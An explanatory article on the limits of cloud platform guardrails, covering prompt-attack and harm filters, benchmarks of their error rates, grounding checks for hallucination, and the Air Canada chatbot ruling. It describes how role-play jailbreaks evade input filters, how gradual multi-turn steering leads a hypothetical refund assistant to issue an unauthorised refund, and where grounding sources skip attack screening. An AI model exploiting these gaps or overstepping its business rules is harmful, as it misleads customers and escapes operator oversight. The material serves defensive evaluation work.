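# What platform guardrails miss: hallucination, off-topic answers, broken business rules and manipulation over many turns

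## What the standard filters inspect and what they cannot know

A platform guardrail is a check that a model platform supplies to its customers. It inspects text or actions around a language model and can flag or block them. Google sells these checks as Model Armor. Microsoft includes them in Foundry, its platform for building and running AI applications, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes them in Bedrock, its platform for running language models. The standard filters are the two most common checks. The first looks for prompt attacks, which are text written to make a model ignore its instructions or safety rules, whether sent by the user or hidden in a document. The second looks for harmful content, such as threats or hate speech, in the model's input and output.

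A conversation can pass both filters and still go wrong. The model may hallucinate, which means stating something false or unsupported by the sources it received. It may leave its scope, the subjects and tasks its operator meant it to handle. It may break a business rule, a condition the organisation has set on what the assistant may say, record or do. Or a user may move it towards a forbidden result over several turns (a turn is one user message and the reply), none of which looks forbidden on its own. This is called gradual steering below. All of these failures can happen without offensive language or an obvious attack. To understand why the filters miss them, it helps to know how the filters work and, even more, which text they receive.

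### How an assistant fits together

A language model takes in text and produces text. The assistant on a company's website is a model plus software that assembles the text for each reply. The software starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might be a single line such as "you are the returns assistant of this shop" or several pages of rules. It adds the conversation so far, ending with the newest user message. Often it also searches the company's documents and adds passages that seem relevant. The model then either answers or writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. After a tool call, the software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it answers the user.

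Microsoft lists four points in this loop where Foundry can apply guardrails: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The tool call and tool response guardrails are available only for agents (assistants that can call tools) and are still in preview.

At each place, a filter usually receives much less text than the model did. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests that developers of conversational applications might want to check only the user's input and leave out the system instructions, search results and conversation history. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists as a limitation that the product inspects each prompt and each response separately, with no record of the conversation. Limiting the text is reasonable because a classifier could mistake a long system prompt full of commands for an attack, and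 shorter texts cost less to check.

### From text to verdict

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail runs all the configured checks on the user's message in parallel. If any check triggers, the application returns a refusal that the developer wrote in advance and discards the model's output. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's response too. If that triggers a check, the guardrail replaces the response with the prepared refusal or masks the private data in it. If not, it returns the response unchanged.

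Inside a check, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) grades the text for each category, and a threshold turns each grade into a decision. The grades are fairly coarse. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, records whole numbers from 0 to 7 for Azure AI Content Safety, the service whose classifiers Foundry uses, and from 0 to 3 for Model Armor.

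| Platform | Harm categories | What the grade measures | A "Low" setting flags | A "High" setting flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content; child sexual abuse material (always on) | Confidence | Anything with a slight sign of a violation | Near-certain violations only |
| Foundry | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Severity | Mild content and everything worse | The most severe content only |
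| Bedrock | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Confidence | High-confidence violations only | Violations at low, medium or high confidence |

Confidence and severity are different quantities. A mild insult that the classifier recognises with certainty gets a high confidence grade and a low severity grade. The platforms also use the same setting names in opposite ways. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes "High" as the strictest filter strength, while "High" on the other two platforms is the most permissive setting short of switching the filter off. A team that moves from Foundry to Bedrock and keeps "High" therefore goes from the most permissive filtering to the strictest. Microsoft's documentation labels the Low threshold "least restrictive" but explains in the same line that Low flags the most content, so the described behaviour is a safer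 guide than the label.

According to Microsoft, Foundry by default filters both prompts and answers at medium severity in all four categories. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." An angry customer can therefore write that to an assistant with the default settings and get a reply, which is probably what most shops want. Google Cloud suggests starting with the High setting for hate speech and harassment and Medium for prompt attacks. It advises against the lowest threshold for general harm categories because it blocks too much harmless text.

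The prompt-attack filter works the same way but with different categories. Foundry uses a yes-or-no classifier to detect attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules, and it treats attacks from the user and attacks inside documents as separate risks. AWS's *Create your guardrail* divides prompt attacks into jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's safety training), prompt injections (commands that try to replace the developer's) and prompt leakage (attempts to make the model reveal its instructions).

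The last step is acting on what the filter detects. Model Armor can either log detections only or return a verdict to block, which the calling application must carry out. Bedrock has a trial setting similar to the log-only mode, called detect mode, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for finding false alarms before customers do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a call that returns numeric scores at any step of an agent's work and lets the developer decide whether the application should block, retry, log or carry on.

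### How well the filters do their own job

Recall and the false-positive rate describe a filter's performance. Recall is the share of real failures that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but also flags every acceptable case. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both numbers but cannot lower either.

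Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* measured both on three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems and so has some interest in the finding that built-in filters leave gaps. The team finished testing before 10 March 2025. It turned on every available safety filter at the strictest setting and ran the same language model behind all three platforms. The harmless set held 1,000 prompts: general-knowledge questions, mathematics, code reviews, image descriptions, and some awkward cases, such as a question about what a "kill switch" is. The malicious set held 123 single-message prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, all of which had worked against some model in earlier human evaluations.

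| Platform | Attacks blocked at input (of 123) | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 52.8% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 112 | 91.1% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 114 | 92.7% | 131 | 13.1% |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions. The row for Platform 1 is uncertain because 65 blocked attacks leave 58 misses, while Unit 42's error analysis lists only 51, which would put recall nearer 59%. The platforms rank in the same order with either figure.

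False alarms weigh more than the percentages suggest, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 are attacks. At these rates Platform 2 would stop about 9 of them along with some 60 harmless messages, and Platform 3 would stop about 9 along with some 1,300. (A shop's customers send fewer equations than Unit 42 did, so the real figure for Platform 3 might be a good deal lower.)

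Most of the attacks that got through used role play, including 42 of the 51 misses that Unit 42 analysed on Platform 1. The text contained the forbidden request, inside a story or behind an invented job title, but the filter failed to recognise it. In a separate run without the input filters, the language model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts. Of the other 14, the output filters of the three platforms stopped 9, 13 and 8. Fourteen cases are too few to rank the platforms, but the model's refusals show how much of the protection came from its own training.

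Results from 2025 go out of date quickly here, partly because AWS updates the models behind its filters without any action from the customer. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, tested the three products by name and found the same trade-off, with higher sensitivity blocking more malicious prompts but also more benign ones. In that test, Azure's filter did worse than Bedrock and Model Armor did even at their lowest settings.

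*TRACE* (August 2026) provides more recent figures for both error rates. This benchmark compares 18 guard models, which are models whose only task is to judge another model's inputs, outputs or actions. PolyGuard-8B, an open model that does well in it, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Its recall of about 90% is close to that of the better platforms of 2025, but it raised far more false alarms than Platform 2. The prompts differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which filter is better. Several other models in *TRACE*, including the ShieldGemma series, wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

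A decent filter at sensible settings seems to stop around nine in ten known attacks, though the exact figure depends heavily on the prompts. That is useful protection, but all of these tests cover only whether a text is harmful or an attack. Unit 42 deliberately left out the optional checks for factual support and relevance. A filter could score 100% on all of these tests and still let through each of the following.

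### A refund assistant with good manners

A hypothetical online shop sells clothes and kitchen equipment. Its refund assistant must follow three rules: customers may return goods within 30 days, they need a receipt, and any refund above 200 dollars needs staff approval. The rules are in the system prompt and on a policy page that the assistant can retrieve. The assistant can also look up orders and issue refunds, and the standard filters are on.

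A customer asks how long she has to return a jacket. The assistant replies, "You can return it within 90 days of purchase." She waits two months and then learns that the answer was wrong.

A teenager asks a shop's AI assistant for five paragraphs on the causes of the First World War. The assistant writes them quite well, and the shop pays for the computing but gets nothing in return.

Another customer bought a 450-dollar coffee machine last week. He has the receipt and wants his money back. The assistant calls the refund function with his order number and the amount, and no one on the staff is told.

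The fourth customer missed the 30-day window by three weeks. She mentions that she was ill and asks whether the shop ever makes exceptions. The assistant replies sympathetically that such things happen. Over the next few turns, she asks what a reasonable exception might look like, gets a suggestion, and improves on it a little. Her tenth message reads, "Great, let's do it the way you suggested," and the assistant issues the refund.

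None of these exchanges contains hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm, and nobody in them tells the model to ignore its instructions. On Foundry, the 90-day sentence should get a grade of "safe" in every category, and Foundry never blocks text with that grade, whatever the threshold. If a filter did block one of these exchanges, it would be for the wrong reason, as when Platform 3 blocked algebra.

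In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski make a similar complaint from the legal side. They argue that guardrails catch clear, predefined categories but miss failures that depend on context, such as financial advice that sounds plausible and is wrong. Their piece is opinion rather than measurement, and all three work for Luminos.AI, which has a commercial interest in AI governance. They attribute much of the problem to the need to run guardrails on every exchange, which leads vendors to use fast, simple parts such as word filters. That explains only part of the problem, because even a bigger classifier with a category for "wrong return window" would lack the information needed to tell whether an answer was wrong.

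### The argument from missing information

A filter receives a text, *x*, but whether *x* is acceptable also depends on other information, *z*. For the 90-day sentence, *z* is the shop's return policy. For the essay, it is the assistant's scope. For the coffee machine, it is the approval rule and the state of the account, including whether a manager has signed off. For "let's do it the way you suggested", it is the previous nine turns.

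The correct verdict can change when *z* changes, even if *x* stays the same. At a shop with a 90-day window, the sentence about the jacket is correct and helpful. On a homework site, the essay is what the service is meant to provide. If a manager approved the coffee machine this morning, the same tool call is right. If the assistant had suggested store credit within the rules, the customer is accepting a normal offer in the tenth message. In each pair, the filter receives identical text and, unless it acts at random, gives an identical verdict, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

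How much error does this force? Let *p* be the chance that *x* is a failure, given everything the filter receives. A filter that passes *x* is wrong with probability *p*. A filter that blocks it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The best it can do is choose the smaller of the two, so its error on *x* can't fall below

min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Randomizing the decision can't lower the filter's error. If *p* is the probability that a text *x* should be blocked, and the filter blocks it with probability *q*, the error is (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(1 − *p*). This is linear in *q*, so either always passing *x* or always blocking it gives the lowest error. The lowest possible error over all texts is the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*), weighted by how often each text occurs, which is called the Bayes error.

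In an invented example, a platform runs one filter for many shops, whose assistants write the 90-day sentence 1,000 times in a week. In 700 cases the shop does have a 90-day window. In the other 300 the window is shorter and the assistant has made the figure up, so *p* is 0.3. A filter that always passes the sentence makes 300 errors, all false promises that reach customers, while one that always blocks it makes 700, all correct answers that customers never get. Deciding by coin toss gives 500 errors on average. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 0.3, and training cannot reduce it while the filter's input stays the same.

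Every copy of the sentence gets the same score, so any threshold flags all 1,000 copies or none. The two rates from the platform tests, recall on the false promises and the false-positive rate, are therefore either both 100% or both 0%, and no threshold can separate the false promises from the true ones.

Overall accuracy can hide these errors. Suppose the sentence makes up 2% of the traffic and the filter judges everything else perfectly. If the filter always passes the sentence, which is false 30% of the time, its total error is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. A dashboard would show 99.4% accuracy even though the filter misses every false return window.

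One kind of error may also cost a shop more than the other. Suppose a false promise costs $20 and a wrongly blocked answer costs $2. Passing the sentence then costs an average of 0.3 × $20 = $6 per reply, while blocking it costs 0.7 × $2 = $1.40, so blocking is cheaper. But blocking also stops the 700 correct answers, so the assistants at shops with a real 90-day window can't state the return policy. The costs change which error the filter should make, but it still can't distinguish correct answers from false ones.

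The most practical objection is that the shop could block the phrase "90 days". Bedrock has a word filter for exact phrases, and at a shop where the window is always 30 days, *p* for this sentence is 1, so blocking it is never wrong. This works, but only because somebody at the shop put *z* into the filter by hand. It fails when the assistant writes "three months". It also fails when the shop extends the window for Christmas presents, because the sentence is then true for some customers and false for others, and the deciding fact is in the order record.

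Text can also carry hints about whether an answer is wrong. For example, 90-day windows may be rare, or a model may phrase things differently when it guesses. A good filter can use such hints, and the argument allows for them because *p* is the chance of failure given everything in *x*. Hints push *p* towards 0 or 1 and lower the floor. They may lower it a lot for public facts, since a classifier that learned the capital of Australia in training can catch a wrong answer without an extra document. It is much less likely to have learned one shop's return policy, and it can't have learned whether a manager approved a refund this morning.

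Harm depends on context too, so the standard filters also have an error floor. When a text gets an unexpected severity grade, Microsoft advises developers to consider whether missing educational, historical or fictional context would change the reading. But *p* is close to 1 for a call to attack a group of people, which is harmful in nearly every setting, and close to 0 for a question about sleeve length, which almost never is. The filters work well largely because the words of most texts are enough to show whether they are harmful. In Unit 42's role-play misses, the harmful request was also in *x*, so a better classifier could have found it.

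### Giving the filter more to go on

The argument depends on what a check receives, so it is not an objection to guardrails in general. All three platforms also sell optional checks that receive some part of *z*, such as the source document for an answer, a list of subjects to avoid, or a set of written rules. The standard filters don't include these checks, so developers have to switch them on and supply the material.

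The platforms are also expanding what their checks can inspect. According to AWS's *Concepts*, the guide to Bedrock's newer scoring interface, a request can contain a sequence of messages, with labels for the developer's instructions, the user's input and the model's output. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a news summary, reports that on 29 November 2026 AWS announced two checks, one for prompt attacks and one for security threats, that use the system prompt and relevant earlier turns. Only selected customers can try them so far, and the announcement included no performance figures. AWS has also put Greenlight into public preview. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* describes it as a service in which customers define and enforce rules for their agents.

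With the right *z*, *p* becomes 0 or 1 for the 90-day sentence and the floor drops to zero. The check can still be wrong, because it may misread the policy page, the page may be two years out of date, or the search may have fetched the policy for gift cards.

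## Checking an answer against supplied sources

A grounding check compares the assistant's answer with a text that the standard filters don't receive. The developer supplies this text, called the grounding source, along with the answer. For the refund assistant, the source would be the shop's policy page. The check then estimates groundedness, the degree to which the source supports the answer. A grounded answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong.

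### Claims, entailment and a score

Suppose the refund assistant writes, "You can return the jacket within 90 days. You'll need your receipt. We'll email you a prepaid label." The policy page sets a 30-day window, requires a receipt and doesn't cover postage.

Most grounding checks first split the answer into claims, statements small enough to be right or wrong on their own. This answer has three. The check then determines how the source bears on each claim, a task researchers call natural language inference. The source entails a claim if a careful reader of the source would accept the claim as true, as with the receipt. It contradicts a claim if the two can't both be true, as with the 90 days. Otherwise the claim is neutral, as with the prepaid labels, which the shop may well send, though a reader couldn't learn that from the page.

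Most checks reject a neutral claim even though it may be true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) follows this convention and argues that a guard needs it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "intrinsic hallucination", a statement that contradicts the source, from "extrinsic hallucination", a statement that the source can't verify. A shop would probably want to treat the two differently, since an answer that contradicts the return window in the policy is nearly always a mistake, while an unverifiable claim about a postage label may only mean that somebody left postage off the policy page.

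A small model trained on pairs of texts or a general language model with a suitable prompt can make the comparison. The method in *Deepchecks* (2026) finds the passages most relevant to each statement, then computes an entailment score for each statement and combines the scores. Selecting passages keeps the comparison short but can leave out an exception on another page. RAGAS, an open-source evaluation framework, uses a language model to break the answer into small statements and reports the fraction that the retrieved text supports. *GSAR* (2026) points out that every supported statement counts equally in that fraction.

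A single false claim can easily disappear when the check combines the scores. Take five claims, four scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.10, and a threshold of 0.7. The average is

(4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.78,

so the answer passes. The minimum is 0.10, so a check that uses the minimum fails the same answer. Longer answers make the problem worse. If one claim scores 0.10 and all the others score 0.95, the average over *n* claims is 0.95 − 0.85/*n*, which clears the threshold as soon as there are four claims. Under an averaging rule, a chatty assistant gets more false return windows past the check than a terse one.

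Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring claim also has a drawback, because it can reject correct answers. If a check wrongly fails 5% of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 23% of fully correct answers with five claims and 40% of those with ten. Benchmark builders usually use this strict rule anyway. Chen and colleagues labelled answers sentence by sentence and gave each answer its worst label, which they describe as standard practice.

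Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, offer some evidence that splitting helps. Their company, Genstrata, sells the checker they tested, which puts separate questions about each part of a claim to several models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. One dataset pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and a faulty summary there is typically right except for one detail. On it, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. GauntletScore got 15 cases right that the component model got wrong, and eight of these depended on reading one sentence at a time. (AI agents did this error analysis and no person checked it.)

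Splitting an answer also requires deciding what counts as a claim. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) ran the RAGAS measure on 20 hand-labelled answers and found that it counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. An assistant that tells a customer, "You bought it on 3 March, so the last day is 2 April," has done what the shop wants, but the date 2 April isn't on the policy page. When the search has found nothing useful, saying so is the best answer available, but a developer who blocks everything below the threshold may block that answer too.

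### Bedrock's contextual grounding check

According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the Bedrock version takes the grounding source, the user's query and the model's response as inputs. It returns a grounding score, which is low if the response contradicts the source or adds new information, and a relevance score, which is low if the response doesn't address the query. Developers set a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and the guardrail can block or merely report a response that scores below either minimum.

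AWS illustrates the two scores with an invented bank. The source lists the bank's fees: opening a checking account is free, keeping one costs $10 a month, international transfers cost 1%, domestic transfers are free, and late payment of a credit card bill costs 23.99%.

| Customer's question | Assistant's answer | Grounded | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fees does a checking account have? | $10 a month, 1% on international transfers, nothing for opening or domestic transfers | Yes | Yes |
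| What is the transaction charge on a credit card? | 23.99% | No | Yes |
| What does it cost to use a checking account? | The late payment fee on a credit card is 23.99% | Yes | No |
| What does it cost to use a checking account? | A brokerage account costs $0.50 per trade | No | No |

The second row shows most clearly why the check has to compare what the two sentences mean. The source contains both the figure 23.99% and the words "credit card", so a search for matching words would find no error. But the source gives that figure for late payments and lists no transaction charge for credit cards.

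Bedrock checks a response for relevance in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is, on the reasoning that the customer's answer is somewhere in it. A reply with one sentence on the return window and four paragraphs about jackets in general would pass. If the application streams text to the user as the model produces it, the user can receive an entire irrelevant reply before the guardrail marks it as irrelevant.

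The relevance score also doesn't measure whether a reply stays on the assistant's assigned subject. The teenager who asked for an essay on the First World War got a reply that was highly relevant to his question. The grounding score might catch the essay, since the returns policy doesn't discuss the war, but only if the application checks such replies against the policy page.

Bedrock accepts up to 100,000 characters of grounding source, 1,000 of query and 5,000 of response. The source limit is more than enough for a shop's policies, but the query limit is perhaps 170 words, which an upset customer can easily exceed. When a request contains several sources, the guardrail combines them and evaluates the response against the combined text.

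The check has two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic applies strict grounding, so reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing lower the score if the source doesn't contain them. It covers English, French and Spanish, and AWS lists conversational use as unsupported. Standard accepts reasoning and conversational replies, and AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for these uses. It also scores different wordings of the same content more consistently and covers more languages. However, it is available in fewer places and requires the customer to let AWS route requests across regions.

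Classic is the default, so a team that turns on the check for a refund chatbot without setting the tier gets the version that doesn't support chatbots. Updates replace the whole configuration, and any update that omits the tier resets it to Classic. The two tiers score the same response differently, so a threshold tuned for one may be quite wrong for the other.

When a developer labels a passage only as a grounding source, Bedrock's other checks skip it, including the one for prompt attacks. If a retrieved document contained hidden commands, Bedrock would still check answers against it without screening it for attacks. Developers who want a passage both used for grounding and screened have to give it a second label.

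### Azure's groundedness detection

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar service within Azure AI Content Safety. Its fast mode returns only a yes or no, which suits live applications. Its reasoning mode explains which segments lack support, and Microsoft recommends it for development and debugging. Developers also choose a domain (medical or generic) and a task (summarising or answering questions), both of which adjust the detector's sensitivity.

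Microsoft's service can also correct an unsupported statement by rewriting it to match the source. This feature is still in preview, and Bedrock's check lacks it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a summary calls a patient Kevin where the source has Jane, and the service changes the name to Jane. For the refund assistant, it would presumably change 90 days to 30, and the customer would get a correct answer instead of a refusal.

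In another example, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This fixes the unsupported number but omits the date, the customer's only hint that the figure may be old. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, particularly in finance and healthcare. That advice matters more with correction switched on, because the service turns whatever is in the source into a fluent answer.

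Groundedness detection supports only English. The service doesn't reject other languages, so a shop with German customers could use it without seeing an error or knowing whether the results were reliable. In a 2024 version of its documentation, Microsoft limited sources to 55,000 characters per call and the text and query to 7,500, and the service returned an error for anything longer.

### How often the checks are right

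Some older tests make this task look easier than it is. HaluEval, an early benchmark, got its hallucinations by instructing a model to write wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 0.996 on it. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the team's new benchmark, use hallucinations that models produced unprompted, and the same method scored 0.67 and 0.66 on them. Deliberate errors seem to differ from natural ones in ways that a detector can learn.

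LLM-AggreFact, the main public leaderboard for this task, combines eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson froze the GauntletScore software, ran it once on all 29,320 test claims and released every prediction. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published system. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of supported claims it kept and the share of unsupported claims it caught. Do Rosario and Atef work at CustomGPT.ai, a company that builds assistants on retrieved documents. They gave 495 claims from the same collection to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and to Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability but no text.

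| Data | Checker | Unsupported cases caught (recall) | Supported cases wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, mean of 11 datasets | GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| LLM-AggreFact, mean of 11 datasets | One of its component models alone | 66.6% | 10.9% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| RAGTruth part | GauntletScore | 90.8% | 15.1% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| News summaries part | GauntletScore | 57.9% | 5.0% | Hobbs and Hinson |
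| ExpertQA part | GauntletScore | 59.5% | 39.5% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| 495 claims, pooled | GPT-6 Astra | 85.9% | about 27% | Do Rosario and Atef |
| 495 claims, pooled | Jev | 76.8% | about 18% | Do Rosario and Atef |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 82.1% | about 29% | Chen and colleagues |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published counts and rates. The TRIVIA+ row covers whole answers and the others cover claims, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Across these results, a good checker misses roughly a tenth to two fifths of unsupported material, depending on the documents. False alarms are far more frequent than the 0.1% to 13% that Unit 42 measured for the standard filters.

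GPT-6 Astra and Jev show how a single accuracy figure can mislead. Their balanced accuracies, averaged over the datasets, were 73.8% and 73.3%, a difference well within chance. But Astra missed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Jev missed 46. Astra was stricter and also raised more false alarms. It cost $8.93 per thousand claims, or about four and a half cents for a five-claim answer, while Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims.

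As a compromise, do Rosario and Atef used the cheap model first and sent its uncertain cases to the expensive one. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims with no measurable loss of accuracy. But sending the same share of claims to the expensive model at random did just as well, and the combination accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims as supported, more than Astra did alone. The saving may not be worthwhile for a shop whose main worry is false promises.

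Detectors are less accurate on long sources. When Chen and colleagues divided TRIVIA+ by source length, every detector's F1 fell once the source passed 5,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up best, dropping from about 0.72 on medium-length sources to 0.62. A current model would probably do better on the same data than this one from 2024. Progress on LLM-AggreFact has been slow, though. The best specialised checker compared in *HalluGuard* (2025) averaged 77.4%, only about two points below the top of the leaderboard a year later.

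One reason may be that people find the task hard too. The trained annotators for TRIVIA+ were individually right only about 77% of the time, so each answer needed several of them. Automated judges also disagree. When *When the Knowledge Runs Out* replaced a small Claude Haiku judge with a stronger Claude Sonnet one, the measured rate of added claims in Haiku's own answers rose from 0.25 to 0.56, and an apparent difference between two assistants disappeared. The pilot was small, but it is a good reason not to trust a vendor's groundedness percentage without knowing which model judged the answers.

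The evidence on the platforms' own checks is thinner and comes from competitors. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven tools on 483 answers to questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres, with official European medicines documents as sources. Bedrock's check judged 62.3% of the answers correctly, RAGAS 62.0% and Vectara's detector 53.6%. Azure's groundedness detection and Google Cloud's equivalent, Check Grounding, fell within the same range. Blue Guardrails compares these results with the 45% that a tool would score by flagging every answer. A tool that flagged none would score about 55%, which is a more telling baseline. Bedrock beat it by seven points and Vectara's detector fell slightly short of it.

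Blue Guardrails' product scored 94.4%, but the company also built the benchmark and ran the test, so the result needs independent replication. The other products' poor results are easier to believe, given what Chen and colleagues found about long sources. For 189 of the 483 answers, the source material exceeded Azure's 55,000-character limit, so Azure's score covers only the rest. The scoring may also have lowered the accuracy of Bedrock, RAGAS and Vectara, because the testers chose thresholds for them that maximised F1 rather than accuracy.

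*Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, an undated test by another vendor, Shelf, found that Azure's service had a recall of only 35%. The test created hallucinations by swapping answers between questions. Models rarely make that kind of error on their own, so the figure is a poor guide to the service's recall on live traffic.

As an assistant becomes more reliable, a larger share of the same checker's flags are false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported material to between 6.5% and 19.2% of summaries. Suppose 100 of an assistant's next 1,000 claims are unsupported. At GauntletScore's average rates, the check would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag 163 of the other 900, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. *Grounding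 Probes* (2026) reports the same effect. It trains a small classifier on the internal activity of a second model as that model reads the answer. The classifier's F1 on RAGTruth was 0.76 overall but only 0.40 for the two answering models that hallucinated about 10% of the time.

A shop could respond by raising the threshold for flagging an answer, but more false promises would then get through. Or, instead of blocking flagged answers, it could have the model try again with the policy page in the prompt, or attach a link to the page. A false alarm would then delay the answer by a second rather than block it.

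### Supported by the source and still wrong

Even an error-free checker would pass some bad answers and reject some good ones, because it measures only whether an answer agrees with the supplied sources.

The clearest case is a source that is wrong. Suppose the shop cut its return window from 90 days to 30 last spring but left the old page up. If the search retrieves that page, "You can return it within 90 days" is grounded. The correct answer, 30 days, fails because it contradicts the source, and a correction feature could change it back to 90. Chen and colleagues note the same limitation in their benchmark, which tests consistency with the retrieved text and assumes that the text is accurate. If the search retrieves both the old page and the new one, each answer is supported by one page and contradicted by the other, so the verdict is hard to predict.

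Retrieval can also return the wrong page. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a jacket and the search returns the rules for gift cards, which the shop never refunds. If the assistant gives the right answer from its system prompt, the check will flag it as unsupported. The check will pass a false answer if the assistant relies on the gift card page and tells her that the shop can't refund her purchase. A relevance score won't catch this error, since the reply does address her question.

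*SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of inspection, treats this as a separate task. One check tests whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question before the model writes anything, and another tests whether the text supports the answer once it is written. The first check would reject the gift card page before the model could answer from it. Developers can also fix part of the problem by adding the system prompt's rules to the grounding source, along with the order record if the assistant discusses individual orders.

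A strict check also rejects true answers that the shop's documents don't contain. For example, a customer might ask whether a wool jacket can go in a hot wash, and the assistant might correctly advise against it. If the only source is the returns policy, the check rejects this advice along with any invented facts about washing the jacket. The shop can add care instructions to its documents or accept the refusals. Telling true from false without any source is a different and harder problem.

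Omissions are perhaps the most dangerous, because the answer may look flawless. A customer asks how to return a jacket and reads, "You can return it within 30 days." The answer leaves out that she needs the receipt, which she has thrown away. The 30-day limit is on the policy page, so both the average and the minimum score are high. Microsoft's guidance on evaluating assistants of this kind distinguishes groundedness, which is whether the response contains anything from outside the source, from response completeness, which is whether it misses anything critical. But Microsoft measures completeness against an expected answer, which a developer can write for a test set but can't have ready for a live question.

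Strictly, the policy doesn't entail the 30-day sentence, because it promises a refund only to people who have a receipt and come within 30 days, not to everybody who comes within 30 days. A good checker might notice this. Do Rosario and Atef told both of their models to reject claims that miss a materially important part or are broader than the evidence. This instruction works best when the condition is in the same sentence as the rule. If the receipt requirement is three paragraphs further down, or on a page that the search didn't fetch, the checker has little evidence that the claim is too broad. Checks built on formal rules are better suited to making sure that every condition of a policy holds.

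### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known dispute over a wrong chatbot answer was also about a 90-day window. The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that the airline offered them, and that customers who had already travelled could request the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on Air Canada's site. According to that page, the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip.

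Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The representative wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay.

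Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He calculated that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 and awarded the overpayment of $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

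A grounding check would quite possibly have caught the error if it had used the bereavement page as its source. The reply implies that a customer can apply after travelling, which the page rules out, so the reply contradicts the source and doesn't merely add something the source leaves out. The rule for combining scores would also have mattered. The statement that Air Canada offers bereavement fares was true and would have scored well, so a check that averaged the scores might have let the reply through.

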